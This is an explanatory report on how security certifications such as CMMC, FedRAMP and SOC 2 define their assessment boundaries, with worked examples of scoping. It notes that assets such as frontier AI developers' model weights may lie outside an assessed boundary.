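# What a Security Certificate Covers: Assessment Boundaries, Intrusions Through Systems Outside Them, and Frontier AI Developers

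## What is a security certificate a certificate of?

A security certificate is a formal statement, by an assessor or a public authority, that a set of computer systems met a standard for protecting information. Customers such as a government department with thousands of contractors, or a hospital choosing a firm to store its records, cannot inspect every supplier themselves, so they ask for a certificate instead. Government bodies also grant accreditations and authorizations, which serve the same purpose.

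Every security certificate involves a standard, an assessor and a boundary. The standard is the list of requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login or the encryption of stored files. The assessor is the person or firm that checks whether the systems meet those requirements. The boundary, or scope, is the declared set of systems that the assessor examines. Companies that announce a new certificate tend to name the standard and stress the assessor's independence, but they rarely describe the boundary.

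Companies that announce a security certification typically don't say which systems it covers. Brillient (2026), a Virginia company that sells automation and AI services to US government agencies, reported in November that it had reached Level 2 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the programme through which the US Defense Department checks how its contractors protect sensitive information. Brillient said that it had met all 110 security requirements and that an accredited outside firm had assessed it. It did not list the systems the firm had examined, but told customers that they would be working with "a company whose security has been independently verified". A company usually has more systems than those inside the assessment boundary. The boundary may take in all of a small firm that does little besides defence work, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Brillient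 drew its boundary narrowly, but readers have no way to tell. *CMMC Phase II Is Suspended*, by the circuit-board supplier San Francisco Circuits, likewise gives the date of the company's Level 2 status, 8 May 2026, and the independence of its assessor, but not the boundary.

### Drawing the line

A hypothetical machine shop of thirty people cuts brackets for military aircraft and also makes garden gates. Its aircraft drawings are controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Department of War's CMMC web page takes its definition of CUI from federal regulations. CUI is information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect with special handling. The drawings are not classified, but the shop must still protect them.

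The owner can bring every computer in the building up to the government's standard, including the ones that handle payroll and gate orders. Or she can move the drawings to one server and two workstations, block the path from the rest of the office network, and forbid staff to keep drawings anywhere else. Security people call this separated group of systems an enclave. An organisation keeps its sensitive data there so that the rest of the organisation need not meet the same standard. The second option is far cheaper, but any certificate the shop then earns covers only the three machines and the equipment that guards them.

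An enclave depends on physical or logical separation. Physical separation means that no connection exists, so someone has to carry data across by hand. With logical separation, a connection exists, but software or network devices such as firewalls block data from crossing it. Logical separation is more convenient, but it fails if the software or devices enforcing it have the wrong settings or someone makes an exception.

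Some businesses can hardly separate sensitive data from the rest of their work. In *Organized CMMC RFI Responses*, Waldron (2026) passed on to the department complaints from members of the contractors' association he heads. A commercial healthcare company wrote that patient records and possible CUI run through the same live medical systems, and that duplicating the equipment to build an isolated enclave would slow those systems down and put patients at risk. Manufacturers have a similar problem. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision machining firm in Georgia, told a House subcommittee on 18 November 2026 that her specialist suppliers, such as heat treaters, need technical drawings, and that nobody can remove the sensitive part of a drawing without losing details the supplier needs. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the hearing also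 covered printed drawings, some of which have to stay on the shop floor however the network is set up. Witnesses also complained that the government marks CUI inconsistently, so companies end up securing a whole package of data, and every system that handles it, to protect a small part of it. The customer's marking therefore also affects where the boundary falls, sometimes without the customer noticing.

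The company being assessed makes the first proposal for where the boundary runs. It traces where the protected information arrives, where people store and use it, and where it leaves. It then records the boundary in a system security plan, which also describes how the company meets each requirement inside it. According to an account of a recent federal settlement, Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), such a plan covers the systems themselves, their operating environment, the security requirements in place and the connections to other systems. The connections matter most for the boundary because each one links a system inside it to something outside.

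The assessor then checks whether the protected information stays where the plan puts it and whether the firewalls block what they should. An assessor who finds an aircraft drawing in the gate salesman's mailbox has grounds to reject the proposed boundary. (CMMC also has in-between categories, for systems that protect the enclave and for systems that could handle CUI but are not meant to.) Once the assessor accepts the boundary, they go through the requirements for the systems inside it. The assessor judges the boundary by whether it encloses the information that the standard concerns, and does not consider whether the company owns something else worth stealing.

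That limit matters a great deal for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hold security certificates, as other large technology suppliers do. Their most valuable possession is arguably their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Weights that a company produces for its own business are not CUI, because the government neither made them nor asked for them, so an assessor checking the protection of CUI would have no reason to ask where they are. Other certificates follow other rules, and a developer can choose to put its weights inside an assessment boundary, but readers cannot tell from the name of a standard alone whether it has.

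### From a contract clause to CMMC

The US defence scheme is a good first case because its rules are public and its boundary depends on one kind of information. It began with a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Defense Department's addition to the general federal purchasing rules. The clause requires contractors to provide "adequate security" for the systems that hold protected defence information. For most contractors, that means meeting the 110 requirements in Revision 2 of SP 800-171, the version in force, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, contractors must also report cyber incidents, preserve images of the affected systems, give the department access to information and equipment, and pass the clause on to certain subcontractors.

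For years nobody outside the company routinely checked any of this, and the department relied on the contractor's acceptance of the clause. In 2019 the department announced CMMC to get away from this model of "self-attestation", as it later put it in the Federal Register (2024). An interim rule in September 2020 required contractors to score themselves against the 110 requirements and file the score with the department. The date of that rule is presumably why *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, dates the programme to 2020. The department proposed a revised programme in December 2023 and finished the rule in October 2024, and that rule took effect on 16 December 2024, according to the Federal Register (2025). A separate rule, which put CMMC into contracts, came out in September 2025.

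A company that scores its own security can overstate it. The contractor Logzone gave itself a nearly perfect score, which a Defense Department audit then found badly wrong. Logzone paid roughly $500,000 in June 2026 to settle the matter with the Justice Department, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). Outside assessors are a remedy for inaccurate self-scoring, but they do much less about a narrow boundary, because even an honest assessor who scores correctly examines only the systems inside it.

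CMMC requirements depend on the type of information a contractor handles. The lowest level covers federal contract information, which is information that the government supplies or a contractor produces under a contract and that is not for public release. The higher levels cover CUI.

| CMMC status | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (Self) | Federal contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year | In force |
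| Level 2 (Self) | CUI | 110 | The contractor, every three years | In force |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | CUI | The same 110 | An accredited outside firm, every three years | Contracting officers may not require it |
| Level 3 (DIBCAC) | Certain CUI | The 110 and 24 stricter ones | The department's own assessment centre | Contracting officers may not require it |

C3PAO stands for Certified Third-Party Assessment Organization, and DIBCAC for Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center. A contractor can get a conditional Level 2 status with some requirements still unmet, but it must close the gaps within 180 days. At Level 2 the contractor must also affirm every year that it still complies, and its status lapses if it misses an affirmation. So even inside the boundary, the assessor's observations come from one point in a three-year period, and the evidence for the rest of that period is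 the company's own affirmations.

### Where CMMC stands

The department planned to introduce the levels in phases. Phase 1, self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2, with outside assessors for Level 2, was due to begin on 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it on 13 July 2026.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave the cost to small businesses as the main reason. According to the department's own report of the announcement, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026), she also conceded that there were too few assessors to do all the work by November. A task force got sixty days to review the whole programme, and the department asked industry for its views in a request for information (RFI), which drew more than 1,100 comments.

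Later in July the department revised a class deviation, an instruction under which contracting officers depart from the published purchasing rules across a whole class of contracts. The revision, Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), required contracting officers to work with programme staff to remove or revise CMMC requirements in new and existing contracts. A further memo followed on 3 September. According to the software vendor Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, this memo was the next revision of the same deviation and wrote the suspension into the text of the defence purchasing rules. Washington Technology treated the September memo as the moment when a policy became a binding rule, which somewhat oversimplifies the sequence because the July revision had already instructed contracting officers to act. But it is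 right that the department will find a class deviation harder to undo than a suspension it had only announced.

Contractors must still protect the information, meet the 110 requirements if they handle CUI, and assess themselves. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, an attachment to the July instructions, keeps clause 7012 in effect and provides for "select Government-led assessments" alongside the self-assessments. For now, however, contracts can no longer require an outside assessor. If a contractor doesn't hire one and the government doesn't select it for an assessment, the same people now draw the boundary, check it, and score what lies inside it.

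The review has not yet changed this. By 27 October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Its ideas include clearer marking of CUI. At the 18 November hearing, witnesses and members of Congress were still discussing how the department might use the pause.

Contractors are still seeking outside certificates in the meantime, as Brillient's announcement shows. Redspin, a firm that sells CMMC assessments, surveyed defence contractors over the summer and found that 78.2% were either still working towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. The survey's figures should be discounted somewhat, since firms that answer an assessor's questionnaire probably lean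 towards assessment. Still, large contractors can insist on a certificate from their suppliers whatever the government does, and only 23.3% of the prime contractors surveyed said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for subcontractors. Three quarters of respondents saw value in Level 2 beyond eligibility for contracts, and the reason they gave most often was independent validation of their security. Contractors are therefore buying the certificate partly as a signal to others, so it is more important that those others know what it covers.

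Davies has made a related point, in remarks reported by DefenseScoop, that handling federal data does not necessarily build cyber resilience at small and medium-sized manufacturers. The machine shop could keep its aircraft drawings in a well-protected enclave while a criminal locked its payroll server and stopped production for a month, and its certificate would still be accurate. The shop would lose business, and perhaps a customer would wait longer for its brackets, but the drawings would be safe. It would be worse if the payroll server, an ordinary mailbox or a supplier's support tool gave the intruder a way through to the drawings or, at an AI developer, to the weights. If an intruder can get in through systems the assessor didn't examine, what can a customer, a government or the public learn from the certificate?

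## How does a defence contractor decide which of its systems are assessed?

The CMMC rule requires a defence contractor to specify the scope of its assessment before the assessment begins. The contractor starts with the controlled information, then sorts its computers, buildings, staff and suppliers into five categories that determine how closely the assessor examines each item.

The rule is section 170.19 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024), which has no legal force, explains the rule for companies that handle CUI. There are roughly 75,000 such companies, according to the department's slides, *Technical Application of CMMC Requirements* (2025). The categories are the same whether a company assesses itself or hires an outside firm, so the suspension of compulsory outside assessments has not changed them.

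### The five categories

| Category | What belongs in it | What the assessor does at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CUI asset | Anything that processes, stores or transmits CUI | Tests it against all 110 requirements |
| Security protection asset | Anything that provides security functions to the assessed systems | Tests it against the requirements relevant to those functions |
| Contractor risk managed asset | Anything that could handle CUI but, because of company policy and practice, is not meant to | Reads about it in the system security plan, and may make a limited check if something raises questions |
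| Specialized asset | Certain equipment that can handle CUI but that nobody can fully secure | Reads about it in the system security plan |
| Out-of-scope asset | Anything that cannot handle CUI, does not protect the systems that do, and is separate from them | Nothing |

For each of the first four categories, the contractor must list the assets in an inventory, describe in the system security plan how it treats them, and mark them on a network diagram. For specialized assets, it must also show that it manages them under its own risk-based policies. Out-of-scope assets need no documents, but the contractor must be ready to justify its claim that they cannot handle CUI. Because the contractor need not list the assets it left out, an assessor who suspects that it has forgotten a machine has to find it some other way.

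The definition of a CUI asset is broad. According to eCFR's *§ 170.4 Acronyms and definitions*, processing includes opening or printing a file, storing includes keeping a paper copy, and transmitting includes carrying the data by hand. There is no minimum amount of CUI. Camejo (2026), in *CMMC Scope*, a guide from the security consultancy TrustedSec, finds that contractors often wrongly exclude machines that hold CUI only briefly or rarely, and that they overlook the routers, switches and Wi-Fi access points the data passes through. TrustedSec sells help with scoping, so it has some interest in making scoping look difficult, but its reading here follows the definitions closely.

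Security protection assets include firewalls, the servers that check logins, and services that collect and analyse security logs. They also include people and places, such as network administrators, outside security consultants, data centres and office buildings, all of which are among the department's examples. The assessor tests these assets only against the relevant requirements, and deciding which are relevant takes some judgement. Camejo gives the example of a log-analysis service that holds no CUI. The requirement to protect CUI with approved encryption is irrelevant to it, but the requirements on correlating logs are highly relevant, as are ordinary ones such as controlling who can log in.

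The contractor risk managed asset category leaves the most room for interpretation. An example is a sales computer on the same network as a server that holds controlled drawings, where file permissions stop the salesman from opening them. The computer could receive a drawing if someone changed the permissions, but company policy does not allow it to. The contractor does not have to separate the computer from the server. Camejo suggests, as an admitted simplification, that contractors presume any device able to open a network connection to a CUI asset is risk managed unless they can prove otherwise.

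If the security plan describes these devices well enough, the assessor doesn't check them further. If the company's documentation or some other finding raises questions, the assessor can make a limited check, but that check must not materially increase the assessment's length or cost. The department's slides advise contractors to document clearly how they manage the devices, to make a limited check less likely. That is reasonable advice, but it means that whether anyone examines a device depends largely on how well the contractor describes it.

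It is less clear what the contractor must do to protect a risk managed asset. Camejo holds that all 110 requirements apply. The department's guide says contractors manage these assets under their own risk-based policies, which sounds looser. But the slides add that an asset that cannot meet one of the requirements is a specialized asset, not a risk managed one, which makes sense only if risk managed assets are supposed to be able to meet them all. Camejo's reading is safer for a contractor, though an assessor would seldom discover that a contractor had followed the looser one.

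The regulation is also inconsistent about where this category begins. The table in section 170.19 limits CUI assets to those that process, store or transmit CUI, but the definitions in section 170.4 also include those that *can*. Read literally, the wider definition would make every risk managed asset a CUI asset, which the assessor would have to test in full. The department's guide follows the table, and assessors presumably do too. Camejo warns that the official sources occasionally contradict each other, and this looks like an example.

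The department limits specialized assets to government equipment, internet-connected devices such as building sensors, industrial control systems, test equipment, and systems that must use a configuration set by the government. Camejo's example is the console of a computer-controlled machine tool. It stores and uses controlled data, so it would normally be a CUI asset. But if it cannot tell one operator from another, it cannot meet the requirement to identify individual users, and it becomes a specialized asset. Camejo stresses that the equipment must have a real limitation, so a company cannot use the category just because it doesn't want to secure a machine.

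### Separation and remote desktops

Only out-of-scope assets require separation, so most of the savings from an enclave depend on whether those assets are actually separated. Camejo points out that a firewall between two machines does not separate them unless its rules block all traffic between them. Encryption does not separate them either. The July edition of the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that encryption keeps data confidential but does not stop it from moving.

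Under the same document, an enclave can send properly encrypted CUI over the company's ordinary network equipment without bringing that equipment into scope, provided the enclave is otherwise separate. But encrypted CUI is still CUI, so a cloud service that stores it must meet the federal standard for cloud services. The department explains that it accepts some risks for encrypted data, such as sending it across public networks, but does not treat the data as harmless.

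When an engineer uses a remote desktop, the programs and files stay on a server, while the laptop shows a picture of the screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Under section 170.19, the laptop is out of scope if its configuration allows it to do nothing with CUI beyond exchanging this keyboard, video and mouse traffic. Without this rule, an assessor could argue that a laptop displaying a controlled drawing is processing CUI, since processing includes access.

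The exclusion has conditions, which the department sets out in its published answers:

- The server must block copying and pasting, file transfers, printing and access to the laptop's own drives.
- Users must do all their work with CUI inside the remote session.
- Only authorized users may connect, and only from permitted locations.
- Logging in must take more than a password, and the extra proof of identity must be separate from the laptop.

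An assessor can check the first condition on the server, which is in scope. According to the department's slides, assessors will check the configuration, and if it lets CUI through, they will treat the laptop as a CUI asset. The laptop's own security doesn't affect this decision, so a laptop that is years behind on its security updates can still be out of scope.

### Suppliers

Contractors often buy computer support or security monitoring from other companies. Such a supplier counts as an external service provider only if CUI or security protection data is on its systems. Security protection data is information that helps protect the assessed systems and could help an attacker, such as logs, configuration settings, passwords and lists of known weaknesses.

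A cloud provider that holds CUI must meet the Moderate requirements of FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorizes cloud services for government use, or equivalent requirements. There is no register of equivalent services, so the contractor has to evaluate the provider's evidence itself, and the assessor then reviews it. If any other supplier holds CUI, the assessor examines its services as part of the contractor's own assessment. A supplier that holds only security protection data is treated as a security protection asset. A supplier that holds neither kind of data is outside CMMC, and the department's guide gives online accounting and human resources software as examples.

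The supplier does not need a certificate, although it can get one voluntarily to save effort in its customers' assessments. It must give the contractor a responsibility matrix, a document recording which of them handles each requirement. A contractor's own corporate group can also be an outside provider, for instance if the parent company runs a security monitoring centre for all its subsidiaries.

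A support firm can come into scope even if it never sees the contractor's drawings. According to the department's slides, a firm that has the passwords to a contractor's equipment probably holds security protection data. But if the firm supplies only staff, who work with the contractor's equipment, premises and procedures, the department treats them much like the contractor's own employees, and the firm needs no assessment.

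### A manufacturer of 300 people

Suppose a manufacturer with 300 employees makes pumps for warships and dairies. Forty engineers work with controlled drawings of the naval pumps, downloading them from the customer's website inside their remote desktops. The desktops run on two servers, and a file server stores the drawings. A switch connects these servers to each other and to twelve machine tools in the workshop. A firewall around the whole group lets in only remote desktop sessions, logins and administrators' connections.

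The other 260 employees share 150 office computers. Everyone in the company uses the same email service and the same identity system, which runs on two login servers. Three administrators look after the equipment from their own workstations, and an outside firm collects and analyses the security logs.

| Item | Number | Category | What the assessor tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote desktops | 40 | CUI asset | All 110 requirements |
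| Servers that run the remote desktops | 2 | CUI asset | All 110 requirements |
| File server | 1 | CUI asset | All 110 requirements |
| Switch | 1 | CUI asset | All 110 requirements |
| Firewall | 1 | Security protection asset | Relevant requirements |
| Login servers of the identity system | 2 | Security protection asset | Relevant requirements |
| Log service | 1 | Security protection asset | Relevant requirements |
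| Administrators' workstations | 3 | Security protection asset | Relevant requirements |
| Machine tools | 12 | Specialized asset | The security plan only |
| Engineers' laptops | 40 | Out of scope | Nothing on the laptop |
| Other office computers | 150 | Out of scope | Nothing |
| Corporate email | 1 | Out of scope | Nothing |

The assessor fully tests 44 of the company's 254 items, or about 17%. Forty of the 44 are remote desktops, which the administrators probably copied from a single template. The assessor tests another seven items against some of the requirements and reads about the twelve machine tools. The assessor does not examine the remaining 191 items, about three quarters of the total.

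Some of these classifications are open to argument. The company might call the administrators' workstations risk managed assets, and expect only a paper review, because they can connect to the file server but nobody is meant to open drawings on them. Camejo limits that category to connected items that fit no other, and the workstations do fit another because the administrators use them to set firewall rules and manage accounts. If the administrators also opened drawings on them, the workstations would be CUI assets.

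The machine tools are specialized assets only if they have a limitation like the one in Camejo's example. A newer tool that could meet all 110 requirements would be a CUI asset, and the assessor would have to test it in full, so buying such tools could make the assessment longer.

Email is a harder case because a customer could email a drawing at any time. The firewall stops the remote desktops from reaching the email service, but that only keeps people from sending drawings from the enclave to a mailbox. Camejo's test is that an out-of-scope asset absolutely cannot handle CUI, and hardly any mailbox that accepts outside mail would pass it. The definition in section 170.4 is easier to meet because it accepts separation from the systems that handle CUI as the reason an asset cannot handle it. Most contractors in this position would probably rely on the separation and tell customers not to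 email drawings. If drawings did start to arrive by email, the mailboxes would be handling CUI, and a cloud email provider would have to meet the FedRAMP requirements.

The identity system matters most for the company's security. The same two servers log 260 people into email and payroll and 40 engineers into the enclave. Under the department's guide, a central service that supports an enclave can be in scope without bringing the central computing staff's other work into scope. The 150 office computers exchange data with the login servers all day, but they can still be out of scope, because the rule requires separation only from CUI assets and the login servers are security protection assets. So a computer that nobody has assessed may have a permanent connection to the system that controls who can enter the enclave. The assessor does test the login servers, which gives some protection against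 an intruder who reaches them from an office computer.

If an administrator leaves copying and pasting switched on in the remote desktops, the 40 laptops can receive CUI. They then become CUI assets, and the number of items for full testing rises from 44 to 84.

Now suppose instead that the company removes the firewall's blocking rules and relies on file permissions to keep people away from the drawings. The laptops and office computers are no longer separate from the file server, so all 190 become risk managed assets. The scope grows from 63 items to 253, but the assessor must still test only 44 in full. The company could claim that its assessment covered nearly everything it owns, even though its drawings would be less safe than before. A wide scope therefore isn't necessarily reassuring, and a customer would do better to ask how many of the items the assessor tested.

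### The password typed on the laptop

An engineer who opens a remote desktop types a password on a laptop that is out of scope. The department lists passwords that open the assessed environment as security protection data, which is information that could help an attacker break in. This seems to be a contradiction, because entering data counts as processing it, so the out-of-scope laptop is processing security protection data.

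The text of the rule probably keeps the laptop out of the assessment anyway. A contractor's own equipment becomes a security protection asset when it provides a security function, and the laptop provides none. The definition of security protection data covers only data that security protection assets store or process. The login server does store or process the password, but the laptop isn't a security protection asset. The remote desktop exclusion depends only on whether the laptop can handle CUI.

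This leads to an odd difference between the contractor and its suppliers. If a support firm keeps a password to the enclave on its own systems, it is probably an external service provider, and the assessor examines its service. The assessor doesn't examine the engineer's laptop, even though it receives such a password every morning and an intruder could use either copy.

The department does not address this directly in its published answers. In the section on scoping, it says a computer used for remote desktops can stay out of scope, subject to the conditions above, but does not mention security protection data. The most relevant condition is that the extra proof of identity must be separate from the laptop. The department suggests a device that generates one-time codes, or a token holding a digital key that the user unlocks with a password or PIN. An intruder who recorded the engineer's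 password on the laptop would then still lack the device or token. The 2025 slides were less strict because they allowed "tokens/certificates" for logging in without saying that these had to be separate from the laptop, so a certificate saved on the laptop itself might have passed.

The condition is sensible, and the assessor can test it because the server enforces it inside the boundary. It works against an intruder who steals a password to use later from somewhere else, but does much less against one who controls the laptop while the engineer is logged in, because the engineer has already entered the code. The department has not settled whether a machine that handles such passwords should be in scope.

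A cautious contractor could list the laptops as risk managed assets anyway. It would need to add some inventory entries and a few paragraphs to the security plan, and decide how to look after the laptops. But the assessor would normally only read those paragraphs, so the listing would give a customer little assurance that the laptops were uncompromised.

### When the boundary changes

According to the department's guide, a company needs a new assessment after significant changes to its architecture or boundary, such as expanding its network or merging with another company, but not after adding or removing equipment inside the existing boundary in line with its security plan. The pump manufacturer could hire a forty-first engineer and create another remote desktop without a new assessment, but it would need one if it bought a competitor and joined the two networks.

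The cases in between are up to the company. In its published answers, the department leaves the decision to the affirming official, the senior manager who signs the yearly affirmation and bears the legal risk if the company doesn't comply. It gives some examples to help:

- If a company gained its status with no Wi-Fi and then adds Wi-Fi, it needs a new assessment, because the assessor treated the Wi-Fi requirements as not applicable and nobody has ever tested them.
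- If it replaces a firewall with a similar one that is at least as secure, it does not.
- If it merges a Windows-based system into a Linux-based one, the answer depends on whether both had a CMMC status. If both did, the combined system may be able to keep the lower of the two. If the Windows-based system had none, the company needs a new assessment.

Before any change that might affect CUI, the requirements or the scope, the company is supposed to analyse its effect on security. The department says that if the analysis finds a new risk that the security plan does not address, the change is probably significant. The next assessment will cover how the company managed its changes, but it may be three years away. Until then, one of the company's own employees decides whether it should pay for a new assessment. The legal risk of a false affirmation gives that person a reason to be honest, but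 the strength of that reason depends on whether the government pursues such cases.

Changes outside the boundary need not affect the certificate. The manufacturer could replace its email service or connect a hundred new devices to the office network, and the enclave's certificate would remain valid as long as the enclave stayed separate.

It is hard for an outsider to learn where the boundary runs. The Department of War does not publish a list of certified companies. Each assessment has a unique identifier, and a company bidding for a contract must give the identifiers of the systems it will use for the work. It may not handle the contract's information on any others. This usefully ties the contract to assessed systems and not just to a company name, but an identifier does not show what is inside the boundary. According to the pre-suspension edition of the department's *CMMC FAQs*, the boundary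 is described in the system security plan and network diagrams. The company holds those documents, and under the Level 2 guide the assessor does not keep a copy of the plan.

### Stricter treatment at Level 3

Level 3 is for CUI that the department considers critical or especially valuable. The department's slides estimate that about 1,500 companies would need it. A company must first obtain a final Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor, and the Level 3 scope must be the same as the Level 2 scope or a part of it. A company can therefore build a smaller, stricter enclave inside its Level 2 enclave.

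Level 3 drops the category of risk managed assets. According to the Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 3* (2024), assessors treat anything that could handle CUI as a CUI asset, whatever the company intends. Government assessors test CUI assets against all 24 of the additional Level 3 requirements and make limited checks against the 110 from Level 2. Specialized assets also lose their exemption, unless the company isolates them on networks with no connection to the internet or any other network. If a machine tool can't meet a requirement by itself, the company can meet it by putting another device in front of the tool, such as a proxy that all connections pass through.

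If the pump manufacturer took its whole Level 2 scope to Level 3, the assessors would test its 44 CUI assets and 12 machine tools, 56 items in total, against all 24 requirements. If it had removed the firewall's blocking rules and relied on file permissions, the assessors would also test the 190 laptops and office computers, for a total of 246. The weaker design adds some paperwork at Level 2, but at Level 3 the company would have to secure nearly every computer it owns, which gives it a strong incentive to separate the drawings properly.

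But the remote desktop exclusion is the same at both levels. The department chose the Level 3 requirements to protect against the most capable intruders, including foreign governments' hacking teams. Under those requirements, the 40 engineers could still open the most sensitive drawings from laptops that no assessor has examined.

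## How do cloud, commercial and payment-card certificates set their scope?

Under CMMC, a contractor sets its scope by finding its CUI and working outwards. Companies that sell cloud services, business software or payment processing usually hold other certificates, whose scopes have different starting points. FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme, starts from the data that agencies put into a service. SOC 2, a type of report by independent accountants, starts from the service a company sells. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard, starts from whatever part of the organisation its managers choose. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, starts from card numbers.

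### FedRAMP

FedRAMP certifies individual cloud services, so a provider with ten products may have a certificate for only one of them. In May 2026, FedRAMP (2026) renamed its approval from "authorization" to "certification" and replaced its impact levels with classes A to D. Classes B, C and D are usually treated as the old Low, Moderate and High. *The FedRAMP Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), by Schellman, a firm that carries out these assessments, calls this a convenient shorthand, because the main difference between the classes is how often the provider must recheck its security.

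Under the older approach, which FedRAMP (2021) described in draft guidance, the provider worked with the government official responsible for approving the service to decide which data had to be inside the authorization boundary. The provider marked this boundary with a red line on a diagram, drawn around everything the assessor would test, and also had to show connected outside services.

Corporate services, which a provider runs for its own daily business, stayed outside the line and could not hold federal data. The treatment of information *about* the cloud service was more complicated:

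- Information about current weaknesses or an active security incident had to stay inside the boundary, or in another authorized system.
- Design documents, equipment lists and security plans could also go in a corporate system, if the provider owned and ran that system and attested to security comparable to SP 800-171, the standard behind CMMC.
- Sales figures, price lists and similar business records could go in corporate systems or ordinary commercial cloud services.

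The distinction makes sense, since a list of unpatched servers is much more useful to an intruder than a price list, but the draft applied it inconsistently. The main text kept vulnerability information inside authorized systems, while a table at the end seems to allow scan results and incident tickets in the corporate ticketing system. According to Schellman, FedRAMP never finished the guidance because the parties could not agree on how much protection each type of data needed.

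Development and test environments had to be inside the boundary only if they used federal data or if federal staff had access to them. A provider that tested its software with made-up data could leave the test environment out, as long as the diagram showed its connections to the live service.

In April 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* proposed replacing the boundary approach with a shorter test. FedRAMP applied the test first to 20x, a newer route to certification that relies mainly on measured results, and later to Rev5, the older route that relies mainly on documented plans. The current text, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), requires the provider to include everything "likely to handle federal customer data" or likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data.

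FedRAMP (2026) defines "handle" as any possible action taken with information, and "likely" as only a reasonable degree of probability in the context. Employees and policies may be in scope as well as machines. Federal customer data is what an agency or its users supply to the service. It excludes account information and usage records that the provider generates, which come into scope only if they are likely to affect the security of the customer's data. A file of administrators' login details would surely qualify, but a chart of monthly traffic probably wouldn't.

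The new rule has no separate category for corporate services, so the provider has to apply the same test to each of them. If its administrators log in to the cloud service through the company's identity system, an intruder who controlled that system could probably reach customer data, so the identity system belongs in scope. Office email is harder to classify, because the mailboxes could affect customer data too if administrators can reset their passwords by email.

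The provider makes and documents these decisions. Schellman describes the rule as handing scoping authority to the provider, and notes that FedRAMP no longer explicitly requires a boundary diagram. Providers must still document how information flows through the service. On the Rev5 route, they must also record how they control connections to external systems, a requirement FedRAMP (2026) lists for Class C. But without a diagram, an agency will find it harder to notice a missing connection.

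The rule also narrows the scope by generally excluding software that an agency installs on its own systems, such as a mobile app. The 2021 draft put such software inside the boundary if it materially affected the service's security. A provider may now describe the software's security in a supplement, but must mark that material as uncertified.

For every supplier in scope, the provider has to explain how it uses the supplier, why it needs it, and how it reduces the risk. The supplier does not need a FedRAMP certificate under this rule. The older guidance required any outside service that held federal data to have its own authorization or be inside the boundary.

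FedRAMP is still phasing in the minimum-scope rule. New 20x applicants have had to follow it since 4 July 2026. Rev5 applicants must follow it from 1 January 2027, and existing certificate holders must follow it from their first independent assessment that begins after that date. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

FedRAMP's public information about scope is unusually good. *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires providers to publish a list of services detailed enough for potential customers to tell which ones are in scope. Since 2 November 2026, the programme's online Marketplace has also listed third-party resources, separating certified ones from uncertified ones. Agencies that use a service can read much more, including the provider's security decisions and information flows, which the provider does not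 have to make public. Rev5 providers have until 1 February 2028, at the latest, to meet the data-sharing rules, so some current listings may be less complete.

### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria. The accountant issues a report, not a certificate, although people often speak of "SOC 2 certification".

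The company's management writes a description of the "system" that delivers its service, covering the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data. The accountant then judges whether the description is fair and the controls are suitable. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

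AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025) explains that management uses a set of criteria to write the description, and the accountant uses the same criteria to evaluate it. *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), a summary by the accounting firm Plante Moran, lists nine criteria. One requires the company to state its main commitments to customers, and another requires it to disclose certain security incidents. The commitments limit how narrow the description can be. For example, a company that promises to back up customers' data every night can hardly leave out the backup system.

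A company seeking a SOC 2 report doesn't have to include all its products. It can get a report on its accounting software and leave out its messaging product. Every report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, as the compliance vendor Secureframe's *SOC 2 Updates* explains. Secureframe also describes a proposal to cut the control criteria from 61 to 50, but accountants will use the current ones until a new version takes effect.

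SOC 2 has no rule that brings every connected system into scope. The corporate identity system is relevant if the company uses it to control access to the service, and a competent accountant would ask about it. Whether an office computer with a network connection to the service is in scope depends on the system description, the risks that management has identified, and the accountant's judgement.

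Management chooses between two methods for handling suppliers. With the inclusive method, the description covers the supplier's relevant services and controls, and the accountant examines them. With the carve-out method, the description mentions the supplier, but the accountant does not examine the supplier's controls. Companies often buy in hosting, software development, security monitoring and backup storage, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, so a carve-out can exclude much of what runs a service from the examination.

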